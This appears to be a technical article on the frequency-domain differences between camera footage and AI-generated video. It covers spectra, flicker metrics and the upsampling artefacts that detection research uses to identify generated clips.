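# High-frequency differences between real and generated video, and why generators struggle to keep fine detail steady

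## Describing a video by its spatial and temporal frequencies

A generative model produces every pixel of a generated video, while a camera records a real one. Telling them apart matters because people pass generated video off as real. In November 2026, a clip circulated that seemed to show the Kerch Strait Bridge damaged by Ukrainian drones. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that its maker had used Google's AI.

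Viewers can still spot some generated videos by their bent geometry or mismatched colours. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) expect these visible errors to keep shrinking and perhaps vanish soon, so they look instead at low-level traces, many of which are in fine detail. Most of that detail is in edges, hair, foliage and fabric. We can compare it across two videos by its spatial and temporal frequencies, which describe how fine it is and how fast it changes.

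### Frequency in space and in time

Suppose a man in a video wears a shirt with vertical stripes, and one dark stripe and one light stripe together span four pixels of the frame. Along a row of pixels, the brightness completes one cycle every four pixels, so the stripes have a *spatial frequency* of 0.25 cycles per pixel. This frequency is measured in the frame, so it rises if the man walks away from the camera and each stripe covers fewer pixels. Broad shading on his face has a low spatial frequency, while the weave of the cloth, if the camera resolves it, has a high one.

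*Temporal frequency* is the same count along the time axis, measured by following one pixel's brightness from frame to frame. While the man stands still, the brightness doesn't change and the temporal frequency is zero. If he drifts sideways so that the stripes move one pixel per frame, the pixel goes from dark to light and back to dark in four frames. This is 0.25 cycles per frame, or six cycles per second at 24 frames per second.

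The highest frequency a video can hold is 0.5 cycles per pixel along a row and 0.5 cycles per frame in time, because the fastest alternation between dark and light takes two pixels or two frames per cycle. This ceiling is called the *Nyquist limit*. A picture 256 pixels wide can hold at most 128 cycles across its width, and video at 24 frames per second can hold no change faster than 12 cycles per second. A faster change in the scene appears in the frames as a slower one.

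A real frame contains far more than one set of stripes. The *Fourier transform* deals with this by rewriting any picture as a sum of waves. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives the small case of a row of 18 pixels: the transform turns the 18 brightness values into 18 other numbers, the amplitudes of nine sine waves and nine cosine waves. Both sets carry the same information, and one can go back from the waves to the pixels. For a video the waves extend over width, height and time:

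X(uₓ, u_y, w) = Σ I(x, y, t) · e^(−2πi(uₓx + u_y y + wt))

Here I is the brightness at pixel (x, y) in frame t, uₓ and u_y are the horizontal and vertical spatial frequencies, w is the temporal frequency, and the sum runs over every pixel of every frame. The formula multiplies the video by a chosen wave, point by point, and adds up the products. The products reinforce one another if the video contains that wave and cancel otherwise.

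The squared magnitude |X|² is the power at that frequency, and the powers at all frequencies together form the *power spectrum*. By Parseval's theorem, the powers add up to the sum of the squared brightness values, apart from a constant factor. A video's energy can therefore be divided among frequencies, and the share above some cutoff is its *high-frequency energy*, which researchers measure in several ways.

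Squaring discards the phase, which is where the crests of each wave fall. Each wave also runs across the whole frame, so the spectrum of a frame with plenty of fine detail can't be used to tell whether the detail is in the hair or in the grass behind it. Field's paper describes the trade-off between Fourier waves, which have an exact frequency but no particular position, and pixels, for which the reverse is true. Gabor functions, which are short patches of wave under a bell-shaped window, have both an approximate position and an approximate frequency.

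### What natural scenes have in common

The spectra of real images provide a baseline for judging generated video. Field measured the spectra of six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, correcting for blur from the lens and film. In all six, power fell roughly as one over the square of spatial frequency, so doubling the frequency cut the power to about a quarter.

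Each fine wave has little power, but there are many more fine waves than coarse ones, so fine detail still counts. On a map with horizontal frequency along one axis and vertical frequency along the other, the waves between f and 2f (an octave) fill a ring whose area grows as f². If power falls exactly as 1/f², the growth in area cancels the fall in power, and the octave from 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel holds as much energy as the octave from 0.125 to 0.25, spread over four times as many waves.

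Field also explained why one might expect this. If the contrast in a scene does not depend on the viewer's distance, then every octave must hold equal energy, which happens only with a 1/f² spectrum. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, reviewed the later work and called this scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

Six photographs are a small sample, as Field acknowledged, and some scenes do not follow the 1/f² law. Field's examples were a field of grass and the night sky. The law is a rough average over many scenes, so a real clip of a lawn may well deviate from it more than a generated clip of a street does.

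For moving scenes the fullest early measurement is Dong's. Dong, in *Spatiotemporal Coupling and Scaling of Natural Images and Human Visual Sensitivities*, averaged 1,049 two-second clips, some from feature films such as *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and some home-made. Single frames again followed 1/f². With time included, the power at spatial frequency f and temporal frequency w took the form

R(f, w) = (K / f³) · P(w / f)

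where K is a constant and P is the distribution of speeds in the footage. The formula follows from the still-image law in one step. Something moving at speed v turns spatial frequency f into temporal frequency f times v. The energy K/f² that a still frame has at f therefore spreads out along the time axis according to how common each speed is, and the spread is wider for finer detail. That widening contributes the extra factor of 1/f. Dong estimated P separately, from the movement between frames, and the measured spectrum fell on the curve that it predicted.

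Slow movement was common in these clips and fast movement rare, with P(v) falling roughly as 1/(v + v₀)² for a small constant v₀. With this distribution, the formula gives power that drops steeply with spatial frequency at low temporal frequencies, close to 1/f³, but only as about 1/f at high temporal frequencies. Fast changes in ordinary footage therefore contain a larger share of fine detail than slow changes do. This may not hold at the finest scales, because Dong worked from video tape reduced to a grid of 64 by 64 points per frame, which is too coarse to show strands of hair or the weave of a shirt.

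### Why motion puts energy on a plane

The link between speed and temporal frequency has an exact form, which Watson, Ahumada and Farrell (1983), in *The Window of Visibility*, derived at NASA while working out how many frames per second a display needs. Let g(x) be the brightness along one row of the shirt, and let the shirt slide to the right at v pixels per frame. Then

I(x, t) = g(x − vt)

Take the Fourier transform over x first. Shifting a pattern leaves the amplitude of each of its waves alone and changes only the phase, so the result at time t is G(u) · e^(−2πiuvt), where G is the transform of the unmoved pattern. For any one spatial frequency u, this is a pure oscillation in time with frequency −uv. Transforming over t then puts all the energy of that wave at a single temporal frequency:

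w = −v · u

In a full frame, with velocity vₓ across and v_y down, the rule becomes w = −(vₓuₓ + v_y u_y). This equation describes a plane through the origin of the three-dimensional space of frequencies, and the velocity sets its tilt. A still texture has all its energy on the plane w = 0, and the plane gets steeper as the texture moves faster. The minus sign is a convention, and *Model of human visual-motion sensing* (Watson and Ahumada, 1985) omits it. If the man jumps straight up, his vertical stripes produce no temporal frequency except at their ends, because they don't vary vertically.

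A thin bright line is a sum of many waves whose crests all coincide at one place. For the line to keep its shape as it moves, the crests must keep coinciding, so every wave must travel at the same speed. A wave with twice as many cycles per pixel therefore goes through twice as many cycles per frame. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, show the same relation by stacking the frames into a block with time as the third dimension. A moving bar becomes a slanted slab in the block, with a slant that depends on the bar's speed, and its energy in the frequency domain lies along a diagonal through the origin.

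Now take the stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel and move them at three speeds.

| Speed to the right (pixels per frame) | w = −v · u | Temporal frequency in the recorded frames | Apparent motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 pixel per frame to the right |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.50, the Nyquist limit | ambiguous: left and right fit equally well |
| 3 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 1 pixel per frame to the left |

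The last row is an example of *aliasing*. Watson and colleagues showed that cutting continuous motion into frames adds copies of its spectrum, spaced at the frame rate, here one cycle per frame. The copy of −0.75 lands at +0.25, inside the range the frames can represent. Counting pixels gives the same answer, because the pattern repeats every four pixels, so moving it three to the right produces the same picture as moving it one to the left. Wagon wheels in old films seem to turn backwards for this reason.

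Analyzing the stripes alone cannot recover the true speed, but a shirt also has folds and shading. A fold at 0.05 cycles per pixel, moving at three pixels per frame, has a temporal frequency of −0.15 cycles per frame, which is well inside the limit and on the correct plane. Coarse detail like this can therefore be used to find the speed when the fine detail is ambiguous.

The extra copies also affect what people see. Watson and colleagues asked observers to tell a smoothly moving line from one shown at a limited number of views per second. The rate needed to make the two look alike was around 30 per second for very slow lines and rose roughly linearly with speed. The theory predicts this, since faster motion tilts the copies into the range that the eye can detect. Only two observers took part, and their slopes differed by a factor of two, so the results support the linear relationship more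 than any particular number. Watson and colleagues also note that a camera reduces the problem by blurring whatever moves while the shutter is open. Computer-made images lack this blur unless someone adds it.

### Where flicker sits

At two pixels per frame, a given pixel switches between dark and light in every frame as the stripes pass. Viewed alone, that pixel would seem to flicker, but its high temporal frequency is an unavoidable result of the shirt's fine texture and motion. A measure that only added up fast changes would rate a real camera sweep across a hedge as less stable than a generated shot of a parked car.

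*Flicker* is change in detail or brightness between frames that neither motion nor lighting explains. Its opposite is *temporal coherence*, where the detail on a surface stays the same and moves with the surface. In the frequency domain, coherent detail lies on the plane set by its surface's velocity, and flicker is energy off that plane.

Suppose the stripes move at one pixel per frame, and their contrast also rises and falls by a fifth every four frames. The main wave keeps its temporal frequency of −0.25 cycles per frame. The flicker adds two weak waves with the same spatial frequency, at temporal frequencies of −0.5 and 0, a quarter of a cycle per frame to either side of the main wave. Each has one hundredth of the main wave's power. The wave at 0 comes entirely from the flicker, but a search confined to rapid changes would miss it.

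Larger failures of coherence produce other patterns. If a generator drew the weave of the shirt independently in each frame, the energy at each spatial frequency would spread evenly over all temporal frequencies. If the weave stayed fixed to the screen while the shirt moved underneath it, its energy would lie on the plane w = 0. The detail would still be incoherent even though none of the weave's pixels changed, because it would not follow the cloth.

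The plane is exact only for a single rigid texture that moves at constant velocity and fills the whole clip. Two objects produce two planes, and bending cloth, acceleration, or a man passing behind a tree scatters energy around them. A short clip blurs the spectrum further, because 16 frames can separate temporal frequencies only in steps of about a sixteenth of a cycle per frame. Analysts can avoid much of this by working on small patches over a few frames at a time. The steadiness of natural motion helps to some degree. According to *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, which tracked individual points in films of natural scenes, velocities stay correlated for hundreds of milliseconds, or several frames at ordinary frame rates.

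Some real footage has energy off the plane even under good conditions. Fleet and Langley (1994), in *Computational analysis of non-fourier motion*, studied moving patterns whose power lies along lines or planes that miss the origin, and they discuss both natural and laboratory sources of such motion. For example, when the shadow of a railing slides over a patterned shirt, it multiplies one moving pattern by another. The product contains frequencies that lie on neither pattern's plane, though lighting explains all of them. Off-plane energy therefore counts as flicker only if motion and lighting can't explain it.

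Adelson and Bergen note that two sets of stripes drifting in opposite directions look like a single set that flickers in place. At the Nyquist limit the two directions are indistinguishable, and stripes moving at two pixels per frame produce exactly the same frames as stripes that stand still and swap dark for light every frame. Again, viewers can tell the two apart only by the other detail on the shirt.

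### The parts of a video generator

Most current generators work on a compressed form of video, the *latent*, rather than on pixels. An *autoencoder* first learns to compress video into this much smaller array of numbers and to turn it back into pixels with a *decoder*. In Pyramid Flow, whose autoencoder Corvi and colleagues used in their experiments, the compression is eightfold in height, width and time, so one position in the latent stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels over 8 frames, and the shirt's stripes would repeat twice across the width of that block. To generate a video, a *diffusion model* starts from a latent full of random noise and removes the noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt, and the decoder turns the result into pixels. Both the autoencoder and the diffusion model need layers that link the frames, or each frame would come out as a separate picture. The autoencoder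 often uses convolutions that extend over time as well as space, while the diffusion model increasingly uses *transformer* layers, which relate distant positions and frames. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from early systems such as Make-A-Video and Stable Video Diffusion, which added layers for time to image generators, to Sora, Wan, Kling and Seedance, which rely increasingly on transformers that handle video from the start. A few models, such as NOVA, are autoregressive, meaning that they build a video piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the ones before.

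## Measuring where high-frequency energy lies in space and time

The spectrum of a five-second clip at 256 by 256 pixels and 24 frames per second has nearly eight million entries. Researchers have to reduce these by averaging before they can compare videos, and there is no standard method. Studies differ in whether they analyze pixels or latents, whether they square the amplitudes, and where they set the cutoff for "high" frequencies, so the "high-frequency energy" reported in two papers can refer to quite different quantities.

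Besides the amount of this energy, researchers measure its *dispersion*, meaning how widely it spreads over places in the frame, or over frames and temporal frequencies. Wu, Yuan and An (2025), in *DBINDS*, compute both kinds with two sums. If d(x, y, t) is the signal of interest, then

E(t) = Σ d(x, y, t)², summed over all places

E(x, y) = Σ d(x, y, t)², summed over all frames

A signal is concentrated in space if, for example, E(x, y) is large only around a man's hair, and concentrated in time if E(t) is large in only three frames. The sums work for any signal, but Wu and colleagues applied them to noise. They ran a diffusion model backwards to estimate the noise from which it could have produced each frame, and took differences between successive frames.

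### The spectrum of the noise residual

Coarse shapes hold most of a frame's energy, and they depend on what the video shows. Corvi and colleagues therefore remove them first. They apply a denoising filter D to each frame and subtract the result, which leaves the *noise residual*:

r(x, y, t) = I(x, y, t) − D(I)(x, y, t)

The residual contains sensor noise, some of the finest texture and any faint regular pattern that a generator has added. Corvi and colleagues take its three-dimensional Fourier transform R(uₓ, u_y, w) and average the power over one of the three frequencies at a time, and then over 150 videos:

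S(uₓ, u_y) = mean of |R|² over w

S(uₓ, w) = mean of |R|² over u_y

S(u_y, w) = mean of |R|² over uₓ

S(uₓ, u_y) is a spatial spectrum, and the other two are space-time spectra. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels appears in the spatial spectrum as a bright point at 0.125 cycles per pixel, often with more points at multiples of that frequency. Corvi and colleagues look for these points because *upsampling* layers, which increase the number of pixels or frames inside a network, tend to leave regular patterns.

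The space-time spectra measure how energy is spread over temporal frequencies. None of the three maps shows how it is spread over places, because a Fourier wave has no particular position. Motion changes the space-time spectra a great deal, and the procedure doesn't correct for it. Compression adds its own bright points, mostly along the horizontal and vertical axes. Resizing shifts these points. In a video shrunk to three quarters of its size, the pattern that repeated every eight pixels repeats every six, so its point moves from 0.125 to 0.167 cycles per pixel.

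*PhysInOne* (2026) computes the spectrum of a whole generated video and of a reference video, without a filter or a cutoff. It then divides each spectrum by its total energy and compares the two distributions. Most suspicious clips have no reference, so the method is suited to grading generators, not to examining a video of unknown origin.

### Curves, ratios and entropy

A spatial spectrum shrinks to a single curve if one averages the power over all directions:

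P(r) = (1/N_r) · Σ |F(uₓ, u_y)|², summed over the ring uₓ² + u_y² = r²

Here F is the Fourier transform of one frame and N_r is the number of entries on the ring. On logarithmic axes, the 1/f² law of natural images becomes a straight line with a slope of −2, so departures from it are easy to see. Li and colleagues plotted such curves for real and generated videos, and for still images. Motion blur, compression and shrinking all lower the right-hand end of the curve, so a lack of fine detail isn't enough to show that a video was generated.

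The averaging also hides isolated peaks. In a frame 256 pixels wide, the ring at 0.25 cycles per pixel has about 400 entries. If one entry and its mirror image were a hundred times as strong as their neighbours, they would stand out on Corvi and colleagues' map, but the ring's average would rise by only about 50%.

The *high-frequency energy ratio* reduces the curve to one number, the share of energy above a cutoff. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, set the cutoff at 0.125 cycles per pixel, a quarter of the Nyquist limit. They measured the random latents from which a generator starts, not finished videos. The ratio depends heavily on the cutoff. A frame 256 pixels wide spans seven octaves, from one cycle per frame width up to the Nyquist limit, and under the 1/f² law each octave holds equal energy. Two of those octaves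 lie above 0.125 cycles per pixel, so the ratio is 29%, leaving aside the mean brightness and the corners of the frequency map. With a cutoff of 0.25 cycles per pixel, it would be 14%.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGC video detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features*, add up amplitudes instead of powers. Under the same law, amplitude falls only as 1/f, while each octave still contains four times as many waves as the one below it, so it contributes twice as much to the sum. The top two octaves of that same frame would then account for 76% of the total, compared with 29% when powers are added. They also first resize every frame to 512 by 512 pixels. For a frame that was 1,024 pixels wide, this removes all horizontal detail above 0.25 cycles per pixel, the upper half of the original range.

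The same paper uses *spectral entropy*, which needs no cutoff. It divides each amplitude A by the sum of all amplitudes to get a share p, and then computes

H = −Σ p · log p

The entropy H is zero if only one wave is present and reaches its maximum, log N, if all N waves are equally strong. For Hong and colleagues' spectra of 128 by 128 entries, the maximum is about 9.7. H measures dispersion over spatial frequencies. Sensor noise raises it because noise is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. H does not depend on which frequencies are strong, so swapping the amplitudes of the coarse and fine waves would leave it unchanged.

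Tracking the ratio or the entropy from frame to frame is a poor test of temporal coherence. If a generator redrew the weave of a shirt differently in every frame, each frame would have nearly the same amount of fine detail, so the ratio would hardly change even though the weave visibly flickered.

### Keeping track of place

Wavelets keep an approximate position for each piece of detail. Corvi and colleagues use the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, which takes neighbouring pixels a and b in pairs:

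low = (a + b)/√2  high = (b − a)/√2

The high values make up the finest band, roughly 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel. Applying the step again to the low values gives the next band down. Three rounds along the rows and three along the columns produce four bands in each direction, or 16 combinations. Every value in a band comes from a known patch of the frame, so the bands can show how the energy is spread across the frame. Wu and colleagues also run wavelets along the time axis, which shows how fast a change was and roughly when it happened.

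Motion can shift energy between Haar bands even when the texture itself doesn't change. Suppose the brightness along a row of a striped shirt repeats the pattern 100, 100, 104, 104. The pairs are (100, 100) and (104, 104), so the finest band is empty. When the stripes move by one pixel, the pairs become (104, 100) and (100, 104), and all of the stripes' energy is in the finest band. If the shirt drifts at one pixel per frame, the energy alternates between two bands. Stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel, like these, are the worst case because they sit on the boundary between the bands.

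For a single number, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, use *Hoyer sparsity*. They first apply a Laplacian filter, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so that only local detail remains. They then take the absolute change in this detail from one frame to the next. With N pixels and a change c at each, the sparsity is

(√N − Σ|c| / √(Σc²)) / (√N − 1)

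This measure of how unevenly change is spread across pixels equals 0 if every pixel changes equally and 1 if only one pixel changes. A person walking past a still wall raises it, while a moving camera or sensor noise lowers it, so it depends heavily on the choice of footage.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, measure place and temporal frequency together. They study face forgeries, in which software has replaced or altered a face in a real video, but the method works on any clip. It takes 32 consecutive frames and subtracts from each a median-filtered copy, in which every pixel has the middle value of its neighbourhood. After converting the remainder r to grey, it applies a one-dimensional Fourier transform over time at each pixel:

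F(x, y, w) = |Σ r(x, y, t) · e^(−2πiwt)|, summed over the 32 frames

The amplitudes at negative frequencies mirror those at positive ones, so Kim and colleagues drop half of them and keep 16 maps of the frame. Each map shows where the fine detail changes at one rate. They argue that earlier detectors, which stacked the spatial spectra of successive frames, were bound to miss these local changes, because a spatial spectrum sums over the whole frame and a small trembling patch near an eye barely alters it.

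However, the transform tracks a fixed pixel, so texture moving past that pixel also produces rapid changes. Frame rate matters too, because the same number of cycles per frame is a faster change at 60 frames per second than at 24.

### Eight frames of one pixel

Suppose a pixel alternates between 100 and 104, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255:

100, 104, 100, 104, 100, 104, 100, 104

Eight frames can separate temporal frequencies of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 cycles per frame. At frequency 0, the transform adds the values, which gives 816. At 0.5, it alternately adds and subtracts them, which gives 400 − 416 = −16. At the frequencies in between, the values cancel out. Squaring gives a power of 665,856 at frequency 0 and 256 at 0.5. The mean brightness accounts for 99.96% of the power, so researchers usually leave it out. The rest of the power is all at 0.5 cycles per frame, the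 Nyquist limit.

A temporal ratio needs a clip longer than eight frames. Jing and colleagues define one that excludes the mean and again sets the cutoff at a quarter of the Nyquist limit, or 0.125 cycles per frame. In an eight-frame clip, this cutoff is the lowest nonzero frequency, so the ratio would be 100% for any video that changes at all.

The most widely used measure of flicker skips the Fourier transform. *VBench* (2023), a benchmark for video generators, takes the absolute difference between each frame and the next and averages it over all pixels and frame pairs. It then turns this mean difference S into a score for which higher is steadier:

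flicker score = (255 − S) / 255

If every pixel alternates like the one above, all seven differences are 4, so S = 4 and the score is 251/255, or about 0.984. Scores bunch near the top of the scale. In the benchmark's first results, four generators scored between 0.976 (a mean difference of about 6.1 brightness levels) and 0.983 (about 4.3 levels).

Subtracting successive frames acts as a filter that multiplies the power at temporal frequency w by 4 sin²(πw), which is 0 for a still pixel and 4 at the Nyquist limit. The flicker score therefore measures temporal high-frequency energy with a gradual cutoff, averaged over all places and spatial frequencies.

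The next table compares three clips. The first is a flat wall whose brightness alternates as above. The second shows the four-pixel stripes of 100 and 104 moving at two pixels per frame, so each pixel goes from dark to light and back every two frames. The third is a wall that changes once, halfway through, as a scene cut would on a larger scale.

| Eight-frame clip | Temporal power at each pixel, without the mean | Flicker score | Score from every second frame |
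| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall alternating between 100 and 104 | all at 0.5 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Stripes moving two pixels per frame | all at 0.5 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Wall stepping once from 100 to 104 | 85% at 0.125, 15% at 0.375 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The flickering wall and the moving shirt have the same temporal spectrum and the same score, although only the wall flickers. *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* (2026) warns that its own frame-difference measures have this problem, and that a frozen video gets a perfect result. One of those measures compares only the average colour of successive frames. It would detect the flickering wall and ignore the shirt's moving stripes, because the stripes never change the average. For the same reason, it would miss fine detail that flickers in place.

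The last column shows the effect of frame rate. *WBench* (2026) applies the VBench formula to consecutive frames, while *Orbia* (2026) takes every second frame of videos that run at 16 frames per second. Skipping frames removes the fastest flicker and gives more weight to the single step. Sensor noise lowers the score as well. A real shot of a motionless wall, with independent noise of about 3.5 brightness levels in each frame, would also score 0.984.

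VBench avoids motion when it measures flicker. Its prompts ask for static scenes, and it removes any clip that moves, using an *optical flow* estimator, which works out how far the content at each pixel has moved between frames. To justify this, VBench reports a test in which people judged flicker in still, slightly moving and strongly moving clips. The rankings of the generators agreed almost perfectly across the three kinds of clip, with correlations of about 99%, though the test covered only four generators.

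Filtering can also hide failures. *CodingVBench* (2026) applied the procedure to videos that AI agents had made by writing code. For one set-up, only 20 of the first 42 outputs were static as requested. Choosing static clips from 25 candidates per prompt still supplied nearly all the clips needed, and the flicker scores were above 99.5 out of 100.

Kim and colleagues' method detects flickering detail but not flickering brightness, because it uses a spatial median filter. The filter leaves a flat wall unchanged, so the remainder is zero in every frame and their maps would be blank for the flickering wall.

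Jang and colleagues' temporal measure gives a stranger result. They average the absolute change in fine detail over the frame, which yields one number s(t) per pair of frames, and compute the *spectral centroid* of that series, meaning its average frequency weighted by power:

f_c = Σ f · |S(f)|² / Σ |S(f)|²

where S is the Fourier transform of s. They interpret a higher centroid as faster change. But if a single pixel alternates between 100 and 104 against steady neighbours, the absolute change is the same every time. The series s(t) is then constant, all its power is at frequency 0, and the centroid is 0. If the pixel instead jumps once and stays put, s(t) is a single spike and the centroid is about 0.21 cycles per frame. A low centroid therefore means that the amount of change is even from frame to frame, and the fastest possible flicker can produce it just as well as smooth motion.

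### Removing the motion first

*Motion compensation* shifts each frame along its estimated motion before comparing it with the next one. Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Advection Deficit*, divide what is left by the total change:

deficit = Σ (zₜ₊₁ − warp(zₜ))² / Σ (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)²

Here zₜ is frame t and warp(zₜ) is the same frame after the shift. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Shifting the moving stripes by two pixels reproduces the next frame exactly, so their deficit is 0. No shift helps for the flickering wall, so its deficit is 1. Before averaging, the squared differences form a map for every pair of frames, so this measure can show dispersion over space and time.

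The stripes are still ambiguous, because swapping dark and light in place produces the same frames as shifting the stripes by two pixels. Their flicker would therefore be mistaken for motion.

A low deficit also requires an accurate shift. Umar and colleagues find the flow with a network called RAFT and interpolate between neighbouring pixels when a shift is not a whole number of pixels. This interpolation blurs the image. A half-pixel shift averages two neighbouring pixels, which reduces the contrast of stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel to 71% and erases stripes at the Nyquist limit. Perfectly coherent stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel, moving half a pixel per frame, would therefore have a deficit of about 0.15 even if RAFT found their motion exactly.

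Umar and colleagues list other causes of a high deficit in real footage, including lighting changes and surfaces that emerge from behind other objects. A scene cut also raises the deficit, because no motion connects the two shots. If sensor noise is the only change in a tripod shot of a still scene, motion compensation can remove none of it, so the deficit is close to 1, as high as for the flickering wall. *World Consistency Score* (2025) also measures flicker after motion compensation, and suggests relying on static regions when the camera shakes.

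Umar and colleagues compute the deficit on latents from an autoencoder to reduce the influence of noise and lighting. On raw pixels, real clips had the higher deficit more often than generated ones did. However, each position in the latents represents an 8-by-8 block of pixels, so the deficit no longer corresponds to a definite spatial frequency in the picture.

Computer graphics allows a cleaner test, because the renderer can output how every surface moved. *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) measures flicker in rendered scenes using the renderer's own motion vectors, and leaves out pixels whose earlier position was outside the frame. Camera footage and generated video lack these vectors, so any motion-compensated measurement of them includes the flow estimator's errors.

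## What the spectra of generated frames show

Researchers found faults in the spectra of generated images before generated video was common. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, trained four *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, on photographs of celebrities. Each GAN pairs a generator with a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. Durall and colleagues averaged the power spectra over all directions and found that the curves for all four generators departed from the curve for real photographs at high spatial frequencies.

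In a smaller experiment, they also trained an autoencoder to restore real images from half-size copies. One version enlarged the picture by inserting zeros between the pixels and then filtering, and its output had far too much energy at high frequencies. Another version interpolated between neighbouring pixels before filtering, and its output had too little. The task was the same, so changing one layer was enough to turn an excess of fine detail into a shortage. There is therefore little reason to expect all generators to err in the same direction.

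Eleven public detectors that were at least 90% accurate on images performed 20–30% worse on videos from generators such as Luma and CogVideo, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Detects Deepfake Video Fingerprints*. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who ran the test, concluded in *Beyond Deepfake Images* that video generators leave traces substantially different from those of image generators.

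Li and colleagues examined the spectra of generated images and videos, averaging the noise in 1,000 samples from each source. Generated images had a regular grid of peaks, while generated videos had a different arrangement of anomalies. Poor detection of generated videos would not alone prove that their traces differ from those in images, because compression is usually heavier in video and could have erased the same traces. The gap between real and generated spectra was also smaller in video than in images, which Li and colleagues attributed to blur and compression in video.

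### Bright peaks in generated video

Corvi and colleagues produced the most detailed spectra of generated video. They took captioned clips from YouTube and gave the captions to several generators as prompts, so that the real and generated videos would show similar scenes. They then averaged the residual spectra for each source.

Videos from Pyramid Flow, Mochi-1, Allegro and NOVA all had bright peaks in their spatial spectra, while the real videos had no similar peaks. Videos from CogVideoX 1.5 and OpenSora-Plan had peaks too. NOVA is autoregressive, so the peaks are not limited to ordinary diffusion models. Corvi and colleagues attribute them to upsampling, which all these systems need.

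A peak in an averaged spectrum means that many videos contain the same wave. Hair or leaves rarely produce one, because their spacing varies from clip to clip and their energy spreads over many frequencies. Some of the peaks are on the diagonals of the frequency map, which represent waves that vary both across and down the frame, such as a faint pattern of slanted lines. Corvi and colleagues consider these the most useful, because compression produces its own peaks along the horizontal and vertical axes.

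The space-time spectra had similar peaks along the time axis, so some of the added detail also repeats from frame to frame at a fixed rate. These temporal peaks were less prominent than the spatial ones.

One weakness of this comparison is that the real clips had already been compressed, while the generated videos in these spectra had not. Close-ups of a real video do contain peaks, which Corvi and colleagues attribute to the codec, so "none" means no peaks of the kind that generators leave. Compression may also have removed regular patterns that the cameras had produced, and Corvi and colleagues did not test camera footage that had never been compressed.

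### A weaker result from the same method

Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *D3*, finding the spatial traces in generated video "inconsistent and less pronounced" than the strong patterns in generated images. Their detector uses changes over time and ignores fine spatial detail, and in the supplement they tested whether that detail would have helped. They took one random frame from each video, extracted the residual with the same published denoiser that Corvi and colleagues used, and averaged the power spectra. The generated videos came from ten sources, including Sora, Gen-2 and Show-1, and the real ones from MSR-VTT and Youku.

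Several differences could explain this. Most of the ten sources date from 2022 and 2023, while Corvi and colleagues plotted newer systems. Zheng and colleagues mention differences in architecture and the compression that videos undergo online. One of their sources, WildScrape, is a collection of videos from the web rather than a single generator. If its videos come from several systems with peaks in different places, averaging them would flatten every peak.

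The number of frames averaged also affects which peaks are visible. In the spectrum of a single noisy frame, the power at any one frequency fluctuates by about as much as its average value. Averaging N independent frames divides that fluctuation by √N. With 100 frames it is about 10%, enough to hide a peak that rises 5% above its surroundings, but with 10,000 it would be 1%, and the same peak would be obvious. Corvi and colleagues averaged every frame of their videos, while Zheng and colleagues used only one per video. Frames from one clip resemble each other, so the advantage of using every frame is smaller than the frame count suggests.

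The two results can both be right, since uncompressed output from recent generators can have clear peaks while older clips from the internet have faint ones. It is unclear how much the results disagree, because both papers present their spectra as pictures and neither gives the height of a peak relative to its background.

### A rhythm of four frames

*VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys patterns along the time axis more broadly, testing 39 variants of 31 generators. Its method relies on the fact that many video autoencoders process frames in groups, often of four. The researchers pass a clip through the autoencoder of Wan2.1, an open generator, and measure the error in the reproduced frames, then repeat this from the second frame, the third and so on, for 24 starting points. If a decoder produced the clip in groups of four, the error dips at every fourth starting point, where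 the clip's groups line up with the autoencoder's.

The main statistic is the share of the variation in error that repeats every four frames. The median was 0.11 for real clips, close to what random variation would give, compared with 0.78 for Sora and 0.96 for Wan2.1 itself. In some generators, the error repeated at other intervals, such as every eight frames in Kling 3.0. In Wan 2.6, it repeated about every five frames, as expected if the videos had been converted from 24 to 30 frames per second.

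Of the 36 variants that Sun and colleagues could compare fairly with real video, 30 had a significantly stronger rhythm (a regular pattern in time). Gen-2 and Pika had a weaker rhythm than the real clips, with medians of 0.05 and 0.06.

In this survey, Sun and colleagues re-encoded all the clips, real and generated, with the same codec settings before the scan, which avoids part of the problem with the residual spectra. The scan is a less direct measurement, though, because a rhythm in reconstruction error shows that frame quality varies regularly without showing which spatial frequencies are affected. A rhythm that repeats every four frames has a temporal frequency of 0.25 cycles per frame, so it could appear as a peak in a space-time spectrum.

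### Comparing a video with its own reconstruction

Even with matched captions, a real and a generated scuba diver are different divers in different water. Corvi and colleagues removed this problem by passing 100 real videos through Pyramid Flow's autoencoder. Each reconstruction shows the same scene as its original, so any difference between them comes from the autoencoder. They measured the difference at each spatial frequency:

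d(uₓ, u_y) = mean over videos of [ Σ |X − X̂|² / Σ |X|² ]

X is the three-dimensional Fourier transform of the original, X̂ is that of the reconstruction, and both sums run over all temporal frequencies. The distance was nearly zero at low spatial frequencies and along the horizontal and vertical axes, but much larger at middle to high frequencies along the diagonals. Part of that difference remained after compression.

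Unlike a power spectrum, this distance depends on phase, so it also picks up detail that has the right strength but is in the wrong place. It does not distinguish too much detail from too little, as a few cases for a single wave show.

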